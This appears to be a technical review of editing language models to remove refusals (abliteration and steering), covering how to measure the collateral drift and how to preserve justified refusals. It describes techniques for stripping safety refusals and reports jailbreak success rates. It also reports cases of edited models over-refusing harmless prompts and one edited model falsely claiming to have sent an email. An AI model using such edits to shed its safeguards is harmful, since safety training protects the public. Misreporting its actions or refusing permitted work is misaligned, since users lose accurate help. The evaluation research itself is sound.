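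The shared features could also explain some drift, because declining is often the right response to a harmless request. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety-related direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the refusal rate for incomplete, unanswerable or impossible requests remained at roughly 30% to 50%. They infer that these refusals also depend on other parts of the model. Damaging the shared features might still make a model less likely to say that it cannot do something. This could explain why Kabir and Tiganj's edited Qwen claimed to have sent an email when it had no means of doing so, but nobody has traced that failure to these features.

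A reasoning model's written working also influences whether it refuses. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) changed internal signals in such models and found that the working partly counteracted the change unless the model could rewrite it. The working also influenced refusal when the researchers left the internal signals alone. An edit that changes the working could change any answer that depends on it, including one to a mathematics problem. This might be why Halloran's reasoning models lost more from direct edits than his chat models did, but his study did not test the cause.

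### Zero is not a neutral value

In the example with averages of 2 and 6, the edit is harmful partly because it treats zero as the absence of refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this assumption is generally unjustified. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. Here, the strength of refusal would be r·h − 2, which is zero for the average harmless prompt. A removal that respects this puts the harmless average back:

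h′ = h − (r·h)r + 2r

Every prompt now has a strength of 2 along r. Harmless prompts keep their usual average, although they still lose their individual variation.

Marshall and colleagues tested their approach on ten open-weight models. The most striking result came from a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent model, which carries a running summary from one token to the next. Plain removal made it write meaningless strings of numbers, symbols and word fragments, and restoring the harmless average made its text coherent again. This intervention is evidence that a displaced average can make a model's output incoherent.

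The RWKV result is weaker evidence about the subtler drift in most edited models. Marshall and colleagues compared RWKV's activations with those of Llama 2 and found that plain removal was an unusually strong change in RWKV. Most abliterated chat models write fluently, so they evidently tolerate the displacement much better. Marshall and colleagues measured refusal and checked whether the text was coherent, but they did not test whether restoring the average would also restore truthfulness or a balanced outlook. Kabir and Tiganj's repair test does not answer that question either.

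Setting the component along r to 0 should shift ordinary conversations more in models where harmless prompts average further from 0 along r, and very little where that average is already close to 0. Researchers could measure this distance in many models and check whether it predicts drift. Ideally, they would also restore the average in half of the models to see whether the drift shrinks.

### Altered signal strength and compensation

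An edit can also change signals that it doesn't directly touch. Most current models rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer reads them. Suppose an activation has a strength of 3 along r and 4 in all other directions combined. Its total size is

√(3² + 4²) = 5

and the edit reduces this to 4. After rescaling to a size of 1, the untouched part grows from 0.8 to 1, so the next layer receives it 25% more strongly than before. These numbers exaggerate the likely effect. If r accounted for only 1 out of a total size of 10, the rest would grow by about 0.5%. Even a small change could matter if it recurred in every layer, but the calculation gives no reason to expect a large effect on its own.

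Editing the weights has a related effect, because removing r from them changes the overall size of groups of weights and therefore the strength of the signals they produce. Young lists this as a possible source of collateral damage, but notes that the variants meant to correct it are documented mainly in blog posts. In his control experiment, two models became much worse at programming, but the adjusted edit he used also removed more of the refusal direction, so the experiment does not show how much signal strength matters.

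Later layers may also compensate for the edit. Earlier studies found that when researchers disabled one component of a model, later ones sometimes took over part of its function, which is known as self-repair. Young suggests that self-repair could help refusals survive an edit, though he did not measure it in his models. Joad and colleagues point to research on "hydra" features, which stay inactive until earlier refusal features are suppressed. A layer that reacts to the missing signal could also react during harmless conversations, where the original model would not have refused. This is only a plausible cause of drift.

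There is better evidence that a removal spreads through the model. Wollschläger and colleagues took two refusal directions at right angles. The projection formula implies that removing one should leave the other's strength unchanged at that point in the model. In later layers, however, removing either one weakened the other. The layers in between do more than add and subtract, so they can turn a change in one direction into a change in another. The experiment intervened on the model, but it measured two refusal directions on harmful prompts, not ordinary behaviour. It shows that side effects can arise without initial overlap, but not that the side effects in edited models arose this way.

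### Why the same edit can have opposite effects

The geometry also suggests why abliteration made Qwen state more confidence in Fafuła's experiment and Gemma slightly less. Suppose each model has a direction c, also of length 1, whose strength goes with stated confidence. Applying the projection formula gives

c·h′ = c·h − (r·h)(r·c)

The change in the confidence signal depends on how strong the refusal direction was on that prompt, r·h, and on how far the two directions overlap, r·c. If r·h is 2 in both models, the signal falls by 0.2 when the overlap is 0.1, rises by 0.2 when it is −0.1, and stays the same when the directions are at right angles. Google and Alibaba trained their models separately, so there is no reason to expect the same overlap in both.

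Fafuła similarly predicts that the refusal direction lies differently relative to a direction for optimism or caution in each model, but nobody appears to have tested this. His results make the prediction quite hard to meet. Both edited models became more optimistic, so if r·h has the same sign in both, the overlap with optimism should have the same sign in both models, while the overlap with confidence should have opposite signs. The product of strength and overlap should also be larger in Qwen, because its average confidence changed more than 13 times as much as Gemma's.

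Measurements in only these two models would not be convincing. If the signs of the overlaps were random, they would match both changes in confidence one time in four. The formula also describes only one point in the model, and later layers could weaken or reverse the effect before the model outputs a number. Gemma's average fell by so little that several small influences could have produced the change.

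Other research confirms that similar changes can affect models to different degrees, though not in opposite ways. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals that stem from a lack of knowledge. Adding the direction for either kind raised refusals most in Llama models, moderately in Qwen models and less in Gemma models. Refusals based on a lack of knowledge are closely related to confidence, since they amount to saying "I don't know". If an edit removed part of the signal behind them, a model might well become more confident, as Qwen did. Gemma's slight fall in confidence would then need another explanation.

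Researchers could directly test whether overlap explains the change by restoring the confidence direction in edited Qwen to its original strength on each prompt, while keeping the refusal direction suppressed. If overlap is the cause, the model's stated confidence should fall back towards the original model's without its refusals returning. The same correction in Gemma should raise confidence slightly. A correction along a random direction should produce neither change in confidence.

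## Can drift be detected by comparing output probabilities?

At each step of an answer, a model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. If an edit changes what the model tends to write, it must have changed some of these probabilities. Comparing the original and edited models' probabilities could therefore reveal any kind of drift, without a separate test for each symptom. But an answer can involve hundreds of predictions, each spread over tens of thousands of tokens or more. The usual measures ignore most of these probabilities or average them, so they can miss drift.

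### How KL divergence works

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives to token x, and Q(x) the probability that the edited model gives it. The KL divergence from the original to the edited model is

KL = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

For each token, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities and weights it by the probability the original model gave that token. It then adds up the results for all tokens. The sum is zero if the distributions are the same and positive if they differ. It is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms.

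Suppose an answer can begin only with "Yes" or "No". The original model gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the edited model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Then

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.037 nats

This number can be read as how quickly an observer could tell the models apart. If the original model wrote a series of such one-word answers, each would add 0.037 on average to the logarithm of the odds that the original wrote them. Starting from even odds, an observer would need about 80 answers to reach odds of 20 to 1. A small KL divergence therefore means the difference is hard to notice in a few answers, but it may still matter.

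For example, if the edit moves "Yes" from 0.55 to 0.45 and "No" from 0.45 to 0.55, the KL divergence is only 0.020 nats. That is about half the value in the first example, yet the model's most likely answer has changed. KL divergence also doesn't depend on what the words mean. It would be the same if the two words were "Sure" and "Certainly", where the choice hardly matters.

KL divergence depends on which model comes first. In the first example, measuring from the edited model to the original gives 0.044 instead of 0.037. It can also become very large if the edited model gives almost no probability to a token that the original often writes. A related measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, avoids both problems. It compares each model with the average of the two and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. In the first example it is about 0.010. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language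 Models* (2026) uses it to compare models before and after edits to their factual knowledge, but calculates it over only the 20, 50 or 100 most likely tokens from each model. This includes any stray token that the edit has made likely, but may miss one that has become more common and is still rare.

### What the first token can reveal

First-token KL is the KL divergence at the first token of the answer, usually averaged over a set of harmless prompts. It takes little compute because neither model has to generate an answer. Young used 100 harmless prompts, so needed only 100 predictions from each model. The first token is also a sensible place to look for new refusals, because they often begin with different words from helpful answers.

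Comparing output probabilities can also reveal large faults in a model's files. Young measured a first-token KL of about 0.07 to 0.10 while editing five versions of Gemma 2 27B, but between 0.40 and 0.49 when he rechecked them. The edited models' saved files lacked a setting that makes the software limit some of Gemma's internal scores, so the software applied the limit only to the original model. With the setting restored and the weights unchanged, first-token KL fell to between 0.07 and 0.11. A high value is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the edit caused the difference.

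A low first-token KL is much less informative, because it covers only the start of the answer. The KL divergence for whole answers is the sum of the divergence at the first token, the average divergence at the second token given the first, and so on. None of these terms can be negative, so first-token KL is a lower bound on the whole-answer divergence for the same prompts, which could be any amount larger. Two models might both begin with "Here" and then write completely different programs. A missing bracket at token 200 or an invented name in the second sentence would not affect the first-token figure.

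Averaging over prompts can also hide changes. An average KL of 0.1 over 100 prompts could come from a small change on every prompt, or from no change on 98 prompts and a KL of 5 on each of the other two. A KL of 5 is enough to reduce the probability of a nearly certain first word to below 1%.

The choice of prompts matters just as much. In the probe study of truthfulness, the edited Qwen3.5 27B had a KL of only 0.034 on ordinary prompts, but it made false claims on TruthfulQA questions much more often than the original. That change had little opportunity to appear on ordinary prompts.

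### Scoring the original's whole answer

Teacher-forced divergence covers the rest of the answer. The original model first writes an answer to a prompt. The edited model then reads the prompt and the answer, and software records the probability it gives to each token that the original wrote. The edited model may have preferred another token, but it always continues from the original's text. For an answer of n tokens, the measure is

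d = (1/n) × Σ [log p(original) − log p(edited)]

Young calculated this average over the original models' answers to 350 harmless prompts that he had not used for editing. These answers contained about 98,000 to 142,000 tokens per model, roughly a thousand times as many positions as in his first-token test. The calculation is still quicker than having the edited model write its own answers, because a model can score all the tokens of a finished text at once but must write new ones one at a time.

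KL divergence uses every token the model might have written, while teacher-forced divergence uses only the token the original model did write, so a value of 0.1 means different things on the two measures. If the original wrote "Yes" in the first example, the teacher-forced divergence at that token is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8), or about 0.118, while the KL is 0.037. The two measures would agree on average if the original had picked its tokens at random according to their probabilities, but Young's models always wrote the most likely token.

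Teacher-forced divergence can also be negative. If the edit raised the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.95, the result would be about −0.054. An edit that makes a model more certain in some places and less certain in others could therefore produce an average close to zero. KL divergence at each position would not cancel out this way.

Testing the edited model on the original model's text also prevents its mistakes from building up. A model that misspells a variable name in its own program may repeat the mistake or make further errors because of it, but under teacher forcing it is given the correct name. A model that gets stuck in a loop when solving mathematics problems may still assign normal probabilities to a finished solution. Finding such faults requires letting the edited model generate its own text.

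### How an average can hide a broken program

Suppose the probability of one token in every 100 falls from 0.9 to 0.09, and the other 99 tokens keep their probabilities. The teacher-forced divergence is

ln(0.9 ÷ 0.09) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.023 nats per token

This divergence would not stand out, since 26 of the 42 edited models in Young's main comparison had a higher one. But if the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, its chance of writing the original model's token at the affected position has dropped from 90% to 9%. A different token there will probably make the program fail if the original token closed a bracket, but may work just as well if it was the first word of a comment.

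The same average could come from a harmless change. If every token became about 2.3% less likely, a token with a probability of 0.9 would fall to about 0.88, and the divergence would again be 0.023. With greedy decoding, the edited model would usually write the same program. A list of the largest drops at individual tokens would distinguish this from the first case, which the average can't do.

Research on knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a model, has a similar problem. *KLOD* (2026) measures how well an edit preserves other behaviour by the share of tokens on which the original and edited models make the same prediction. It scores new facts by the share of tokens that the edited model predicts correctly, so an answer with 99 correct tokens out of 100 scores 99%, even if the wrong token is the name that the question asked for. *KLOD* also describes a stricter score that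 counts an answer only if every token is right. This suits a date or a name, but would be too strict for a long answer, which can have many acceptable wordings.

A report on a model's programs could give the largest drops in probability, along with the share of positions where the original model's token is no longer the edited model's first choice.

### Do these measures predict lost ability?

Young compared both measures with changes in capability in 56 edited models. He defined capability as the average score on five tests of knowledge, school mathematics, instruction following and two kinds of Python task. He used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which is −1 if greater divergence always goes with a greater loss of capability, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

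The rank correlation (ρ) between first-token KL and capability was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.24. For teacher-forced divergence, it was −0.48, with an interval from −0.66 to −0.24. Models that moved further from the original over whole answers therefore tended to lose more ability, while first-token KL was not useful for ranking them. Even so, teacher-forced divergence accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the models' capability ranks (ρ² = 0.23).

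The first result is limited because Young kept only edits with a first-token KL of at most 0.1, so he could not observe what happens at much higher values. Among the 42 main models, first-token KL ranged from 0.018 to 0.100, roughly a factor of six. Teacher-forced divergence had no such limit and ranged from 0.004 to 0.279, a factor of 70. A narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect. The result shows that among models that have already passed the 0.1 limit, a lower first-token KL is not evidence of less damage. This matters to people choosing between edited models with similarly low figures, but it does not show that a first-token KL of 3 would be harmless.

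Young calculated first-token KL on the 100 prompts that the editing program had used to keep that measure low, but calculated teacher-forced divergence on 350 new prompts. Some of the advantage of teacher-forced divergence could therefore come from the new prompts rather than from covering the whole answer. Calculating first-token KL on the 350 new prompts would help to separate these explanations. The 56 models also came from only ten originals, so they are not fully independent cases.

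Either number can be misleading for individual models. The adjusted edits in the table come from the control experiment described earlier, in which Young corrected for the way some models rescale each layer's output. The averages for the standard edits and for the alternative edits of the Gemma models are calculated from his individual test scores.

| Original model | Edit | First-token KL | Teacher-forced divergence | Average capability change |
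|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Standard | 0.069 | 0.007 | −0.5 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Adjusted | 0.061 | 0.128 | −21.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Alternative | 0.085 | 0.279 | −2.2 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | Standard | 0.037 | 0.088 | −1.4 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | Adjusted | 0.085 | 0.196 | −8.1 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | Alternative | 0.049 | 0.055 | −4.2 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | Alternative | 0.099 | 0.161 | +0.2 points |

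The adjusted edit of Gemma 4 lost 21.4 points and the standard edit lost almost none, although the adjusted edit had a slightly lower first-token KL. Teacher-forced divergence clearly separated the two, at 0.128 for the adjusted edit and 0.007 for the standard one. The adjusted edit of OLMo 2 lost 8.1 points and was also within the first-token limit of 0.1. Young's adjusted edits of two other models, Gemma 2 27B and Olmo 3.1 32B, had the highest first-token KL of the four, at 0.097 and 0.099, but he detected no loss on any of the five tests. With only four cases, this reversed order could be due to chance, but the results show that the limit offers little protection against severe damage.

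Teacher-forced divergence doesn't always match the loss of ability either. The alternative edit of Gemma 4 had the highest divergence of all but lost only 2.2 points. The adjusted edit had less than half that divergence and lost about ten times as many points. The alternative edit of OLMo 2 lost more ability than the standard edit but had a lower divergence. A threshold strict enough to reject all the damaged models in the table would also reject Gemma 2, which lost no measurable ability.

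Part of the reason may be that some of the divergence is intended. Of Young's 350 harmless prompts, 250 were alarming-sounding ones from XSTest, and the original models refused between 4.3% and 22.3% of all 350. When the original model refuses a harmless prompt, a successful edit has to make that refusal less likely, which adds to the divergence even though the editor wanted the change. This could help explain why four edited models from other publishers had divergences between 0.085 and 0.151, while their average test scores fell by less than a point. Calculating the divergence separately for prompts that the original model answered would give a better measure of drift.

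The figures are also hard to compare between model families, because models divide text into tokens differently and start with different levels of certainty. The original Gemma 4 gave the tokens in its own answers an average probability of about 90%, compared with about 59% for the original OLMo 2 (geometric means, calculated from the average log-probabilities that Young reports). The same divergence may therefore have different consequences in the two models.

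### What a sound check combines

Some kinds of drift will remain hard to find even with better averages. Suppose a model must predict whether a share price will rise or fall, and an edit moves the probability that it predicts a rise from 50% to 62%. That is about as large as the change in optimism that Fafuła found in Gemma. The KL divergence at the deciding token is only 0.030. If the rest of a 200-token answer stays the same, the average per token is 0.00015, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary numerical differences. The shift matters because it goes in the same direction in one decision after another. Counting the model's decisions would show that direction, which KL divergence does not record.

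A sound check therefore combines a comparison of probabilities with tests of what the edited model writes and does:

| Check | Symptoms it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Both models' answers to the same ordinary prompts, marked by someone who doesn't know which model wrote them | Changes in tone, false claims, loops and unfinished answers | Rare errors, unless there are many answers |
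| Divergence over whole answers, with the largest drops listed separately | Possible token-level corruption and other changes late in an answer | Whether a change is good or bad, and mistakes that build up in the model's own writing |
| Refusals of safe prompts | False refusals that remain, and new ones | Changes in answers that are not refusals |
| Programs run against tests | Lost brackets, misspelt names and faulty methods | Errors in comments or in lines that the tests never run |
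| A behavioural test on a task that the original never refuses | Shifts in optimism, confidence or flattery | Any behaviour outside the task |

All of these checks need a baseline. For probabilities, the most useful one is an unedited copy of the original model, saved and loaded the same way as the edited model. Any divergence between this copy and the original must come from the files, the software or the hardware. Such a copy of Gemma 2 would have made the missing setting obvious at once. For tests in which words are sampled at random, repeated answers from the original model show how much variation to expect without any edit.

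The check also has to be run on the finished file. Young measured first-token KL again after saving 46 edited models, and the typical change was negligible. But the KL for one edited Qwen2.5 32B, which he had to recalculate on a different type of graphics card, rose from 0.062 to 0.098. For the alternative edit of Gemma 4, it rose from 0.085 to 0.107, above the limit the edit had originally met.

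People also need to check refusal counts. Young relied mainly on one automatic judge, which labels each answer as a refusal or not, and nobody has validated that judge on the answers of edited models. He suggests that people label a random sample of the answers on which automatic judges disagree, and a smaller sample of those on which they agree. If the error rate among the disagreements is near 10%, labelling 100 of them would estimate it to within about 6 percentage points. The smaller sample matters because two judges can make the same mistake.

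No study has established a level of divergence below which an edited model can safely be treated as unchanged. High divergence can come from anything from a removed false refusal to a new tone, so if the model's programs still run and its facts are right, the next step is to find out which answers changed. If the edited model fails more programs than the original, those failures are better evidence about its coding than a low divergence.

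## Which objectives limit the damage, and how well do they work?

An edit meant to fix over-refusal should make the model answer the safe prompts it used to refuse, without losing its justified refusals or changing its other behaviour. These goals conflict because false and justified refusals share much of their internal mechanism, and the directions that control them also carry other information. An objective is a formula that scores each possible edit against such goals, so that people or software can pick the edit with the lowest score.

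### Penalties and caps

For an edit e, let F be the share of safe prompts that the edited model still refuses, J the share of justified refusals that the edit has removed, and D a measure of how far the model's other behaviour has moved from the original's. One objective is to minimise

F(e) + a·J(e) + b·D(e)

The penalty weights a and b set how heavily lost justified refusals and drift count against the edit. Suppose one edit leaves 10% of false refusals in place and removes 6% of justified ones, while another leaves 20% and removes 1%. Ignoring drift, a weight of a = 1 gives them scores of 16 and 21, so the first edit is better because its score is lower. With a = 3, the scores are 28 and 23, so the second is better. Experiments can't determine the right weight, because it depends on how bad each mistake would be. The makers of a chatbot for children would want a larger value of a than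 a criminal court would.

The editor could instead cap J, for example by minimising F on the condition that J stays below 2%. This rules out the first edit however many false refusals it removes. With a penalty, a large enough reduction in false refusals could always make up for the loss of justified ones. But the cap gives no reason to prefer an edit that removes no justified refusals to one that removes 1.9% of them.

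Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, combined the two approaches. They studied steering vectors, directions that people add to a model's activations to change some trait, such as how much it seeks power. Adding one can weaken justified refusals by accident. Li and Kasneci searched for the part of each vector that did this and removed it, with one cap on how much of the intended effect they could lose and another on new false refusals. For a side effect M with a cap of M₀, they adjusted the penalty weight a after every step of the search:

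a ← max(0, a + η(M − M₀))

Here η is a small positive number. The weight grows while the side effect exceeds its cap and shrinks once it is within the cap, so nobody has to tune the weight by trial and error. The final result is not guaranteed to meet every cap, although it came close in their experiments.

### Separating false refusals from justified ones

Wang and colleagues built the second goal, keeping justified refusals, into the direction they removed. They started with a model's average activations for three sets of prompts: harmful ones (H), ordinary harmless ones (N), and safe ones that sound harmful (S). Two subtractions give a true-refusal vector v and a false-refusal vector w:

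v = H − N and w = S − N

The vectors overlap because harmful prompts and harmful-sounding ones differ from ordinary prompts in similar ways. The model tends to refuse both, and both contain words such as "kill". Its representations of refusal and of alarming words can contribute to both vectors, so removing w also removes part of the signal along v.

To prevent this, Wang and colleagues scaled v to a length of 1 and subtracted from w the part that lies along it:

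w′ = w − (v·w)v

This is the projection formula from earlier, applied to a direction instead of a prompt's activations. The new vector has no overlap with v, since v·v = 1:

v·w′ = v·w − (v·w)(v·v) = 0

For example, if v is (1, 0) and w is (3, 4), then v·w is 3 and w′ is (0, 4). Suppose a harmful prompt has activations (5, 0), which lie entirely along v. Removing the direction of w would reduce the strength along v from 5 to 3.2, perhaps too little to trigger a refusal. Removing the direction of w′ would leave it at 5.

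The table shows how often Llama 2 7B complied with prompts before and after this step. OR-Bench-Hard, like XSTest, contains safe prompts that sound harmful.

| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful prompts | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| w removed | 46.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| w′ removed | 3.1% | 65.6% | 57.6% |

Lower is better in the first column, so the fall from 46.1% to 3.1% means that the separation preserved nearly all justified refusals. It also lowered the figures in the other two columns, where higher is better. The model answered every OR-Bench-Hard prompt after the cruder edit but only about two-thirds of them after the more careful one. Some false refusals evidently depend on the same signal as justified ones, so an edit that protects that signal also preserves those false refusals.

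The problem that the separation addresses also occurs in models that take speech as input. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that simple steering against over-refusal reduced it somewhat in these models but could also reduce justified refusals.

Wang and colleagues could also subtract only a fraction c of the overlap:

w′ = w − c(v·w)v

With c = 1, Llama 2 refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. With c = 0.8 it replied but advised against doing so, and with c = 0.6 it gave instructions. But at 0.6 it also outlined a shopping tool that would set prices by customers' gender, income and ethnicity, a request it had refused at 0.8. The same number controls refusal of both kinds of request, which fits Joad and colleagues' description of steering as a "coarse behavioral knob". The exception was the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, whose compliance with harmful prompts stayed low as c fell.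 Wang and colleagues infer that its two vectors were already well separated.

### How well the separation works

Wang and colleagues edited five models and compared them with the originals on MMLU, on a set of school science questions, and on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia. The largest fall on either set of questions was 1.1 points, and the predictions hardly changed. They discarded any vector that raised first-token KL above 0.2, and they credit this cap for the stable MMLU scores. The cap may have helped less than they think, since Young found severe losses in programming even with a stricter cap of 0.1.

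The benefit varied more than the damage. Compliance with OR-Bench-Hard rose by 51 points in the smallest Llama 2 but by only 13 in Gemma 7B, and Llama 2 13B still refused almost three-quarters of the prompts. The figures also depend on how the researchers identified refusals, which for the table was by stock phrases. When they used a trained classifier instead, the smallest Llama 2's compliance with harmful prompts rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, or from about 2 to 7 of 128 prompts. For what appears to be the same XSTest comparison, the paper elsewhere gives 42.4% rather than 57.6% after the edit.

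Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, retested the method on three of the same models, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the judge. The table gives some of their results before and after the edit. CoCoNot is another test of over-refusal, and the JailbreakBench column shows how often the model responded safely to harmful requests.

| Model | OR-Bench-Hard compliance | CoCoNot compliance | JailbreakBench safety | MMLU |
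|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 62.3% → 67.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 90% → 87% | 50.6% → 50.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.5% → 67.9% | 72.0% → 81.0% | 96% → 95% | 46.8% → 46.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.0% → 60.0% | 68.1% → 77.8% | 96% → 95% | 53.7% → 53.5% |

Across the full comparison, over-refusal decreased on all five tests in all three models. Safety scores fell on both tests in every model, by 0.4 to 3.5 points. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning also fell in every model, always by less than one point. Any one of these 12 drops could be noise, but together they suggest a small real loss. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their results largely support Wang and colleagues' claim that the edit reduces false refusals with little loss in the skills tested.

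A more serious concern is that refusal may involve several directions, in which case subtracting v alone leaves the others unprotected. Li and Kasneci tried the same kind of subtraction, removing the standard refusal direction from each of their steering vectors. They measured how often jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards) produced an unsafe answer.

| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction subtracted | Li and Kasneci's method |
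|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The subtraction undid less than half of the damage in each model. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also found that subtraction reduced the loss of safety but didn't fully reverse it. Its vectors were designed for purposes other than reducing false refusals, so the result might not carry over to w′. Wang and colleagues tested only direct harmful requests, so their low compliance rates don't measure how well the edited models would resist a jailbreak.

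### Limiting changes to harmless answers

The first part of the objective's penalty for drift usually compares the two models' output probabilities on harmless prompts. The tokens it includes determine what it protects. Li and Kasneci compared the probabilities of all possible tokens at each of 16 positions to preserve a steering vector's intended effect. To prevent new false refusals, they looked at just the first four tokens and added up the terms of the KL formula only for a short list of words that often begin a refusal, such as "cannot". The short list suited their purpose because they wanted to leave the vector free to change everything else, but it would protect ordinary answers poorly. It would miss a wrong fact, a stray bracket, or a refusal that begins with other words.

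Penalizing differences from the original model on ordinary text can protect more. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that such a penalty nearly eliminated the loss of skill, although the study did not involve refusal.

### Protecting other directions and signal strength

An editor can also protect directions that the model uses for ordinary tasks. If s is such a direction, with a length of 1 and at right angles to v, the same subtraction removes its overlap with the edit:

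w″ = w′ − (s·w′)s

Cristofano reported less drift when an edit avoided overlapping signals for logic, coding and style. This protects only the directions that researchers have listed and found. Later layers can also spread the change, so a signal may shift even if the edit avoids it. Each protected direction leaves less of the false-refusal signal to remove, and with too many the edit no longer reduces false refusals.

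Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to training. In safety training, examples that pair harmful requests with refusals push the weights in a few similar directions, and these pushes can also make the model more likely to refuse safe prompts that sound harmful. Let g be the change to the weights that would teach the model to answer such a safe prompt, and Pg the part of g that lies along the refusal directions. Their method uses

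g′ = g − Pg

The helpful examples then no longer counteract the refusal examples along those directions, and the refusal training stays intact. The researchers also trained the model to represent harmful prompts differently from prompts that only sound harmful.

The combined method raised Llama 2 7B's compliance with OR-Bench-Hard from 26.5% to 77.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples raised it to 66.0%. Neither caused a loss on JailbreakBench or MMLU. Most of the improvement in this model therefore came from well-chosen examples, and the additional constraints contributed the last 11 points.

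Another constraint preserves the vector's length. Subtracting part of a vector makes it shorter, which weakens its intended effect, so Li and Kasneci's formula stretches it back to its original length. In the example with w = (3, 4), the subtraction leaves (0, 4), and multiplying by 5/4 gives (0, 5), which is as long as w. Editors can rescale weights for the same reason, so that later layers receive signals of about the usual strength. Rescaling also strengthens anything unwanted that remains in the vector, by 25% in this example.

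### Acting only when a condition is met

Permanent edits affect every prompt. A conditional method changes the activations only when a test triggers the change, so it could in principle leave responses to requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas unchanged.

SCANS, a method for reducing over-refusal, first classifies a request as harmful or safe, then steers the model towards or away from refusing. Its success depends on that classification. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, SCANS raised Llama 2 7B's compliance with the safe prompts in OKTest from 76% to 98%, but lowered Gemma 7B's from 64% to 56%. Gemma's compliance with safe XSTest prompts also fell, from 70% to 56%.

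The evidence conflicts on whether SCANS harms other skills. Wang and colleagues reported that Llama 2 7B scored 40.5% on MMLU with SCANS and 47.2% with their own edit, and concluded that SCANS sacrificed general ability. However, they had copied the SCANS score from the paper that introduced the method. Chen and colleagues tested the unedited model and both methods under the same conditions, and the model scored 46.8% both unedited and with SCANS. The apparent loss probably came from a difference between the tests.

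A condition can also control the strength of a change. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, used the rule

h′ = h + α × max(0, u·h + b) × z

Here h is the model's current activations, z the direction to add, and α the overall strength. The rule changes nothing when u·h + b is negative, and the change grows as that value rises above zero. Lowet and Kurzeja wanted to make models harder to misuse, which is the opposite aim to that of a refusal-removal edit. They trained the rule on stories and advice in which an AI system follows a set of principles.

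In Qwen3.5 4B, knowledge and mathematics scores hardly changed, but programming and tool use scores fell. Lowet and Kurzeja also trained a second version on similar documents about careful work that contained no moral principles. They subtracted its effect from that of the first version to cancel changes that both sets of documents cause, such as a shift in style or format. This made the losses in programming and tool use substantially smaller, but the model still refused 10 to 18 percentage points more safe prompts than before. A condition learned from stories and advice therefore did not prevent the change from affecting code or harmless requests.

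### What an objective leaves out

Li and Kasneci showed what happens when an objective omits a goal by repeating their search on Llama 3.1 8B without one or both caps. The figures are changes from the model without steering. The intended effect, a greater willingness to accept correction, was measured on a scale of 0 to 10.

| Objective | Jailbreak success | Intended effect | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
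| Steering without any repair | +18.4 points | +1.68 | −1.8 points |
| Repair with both caps | +1.6 points | +1.75 | −1.8 points |
| No cap on false refusals | +0.2 points | +1.50 | +13.2 points |
| No cap on lost effect | −0.7 points | −1.34 | +9.8 points |
| Neither cap | −0.7 points | −4.15 | +50.4 points |

Without the caps, the search found solutions that were slightly safer but much worse in other ways. With neither cap, the model became safe largely by refusing requests, including about half of the harmless ones. Anyone selecting on jailbreak success alone would have chosen that version.

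If the objective for an over-refusal edit measures damage only on general-knowledge questions, two edited models that answer them equally well get the same damage score, even if one no longer closes brackets in its code. Adding a few programming prompts may not help much, because large changes on two or three prompts can have little effect on an average over a hundred. Separate limits on the average change for code, factual questions and everyday advice would catch damage that one overall average hides.

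Even with the right prompts, an objective can go wrong if it uses a poor measure. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the true-refusal vector in Llama 2 7B, one of its TruthfulQA scores rose from 45.3 to 64.6, while its performance on general tasks fell. They found that the model had become more conservative and declined to answer more often, which the test rewarded. An objective that aimed to raise this score could therefore make a model more cautious rather than more truthful. The result also supports the idea that edited models lose points on TruthfulQA partly because they become less likely to give negative or cautious answers.

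### Do broader prompts and held-out tests help?

An editor can improve the objective by adding more kinds of prompt, then test the result on held-out prompts, which played no part in making or choosing the edit. There is good evidence that this works for refusals. Li and Kasneci used three simple kinds of jailbreak in their search, then tested three automated kinds they had left out. At the strongest setting, one of the automated kinds succeeded 47.7 points more often in the steered Qwen2.5 14B than in the original. After the repair, the difference was 1.4 points.

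Chen and colleagues found similar generalisation with safe prompts. They trained on examples from three collections and tested on two others, where their method raised Llama 2 13B's compliance from 72% to 97% on one and from 68% to 89% on the other.

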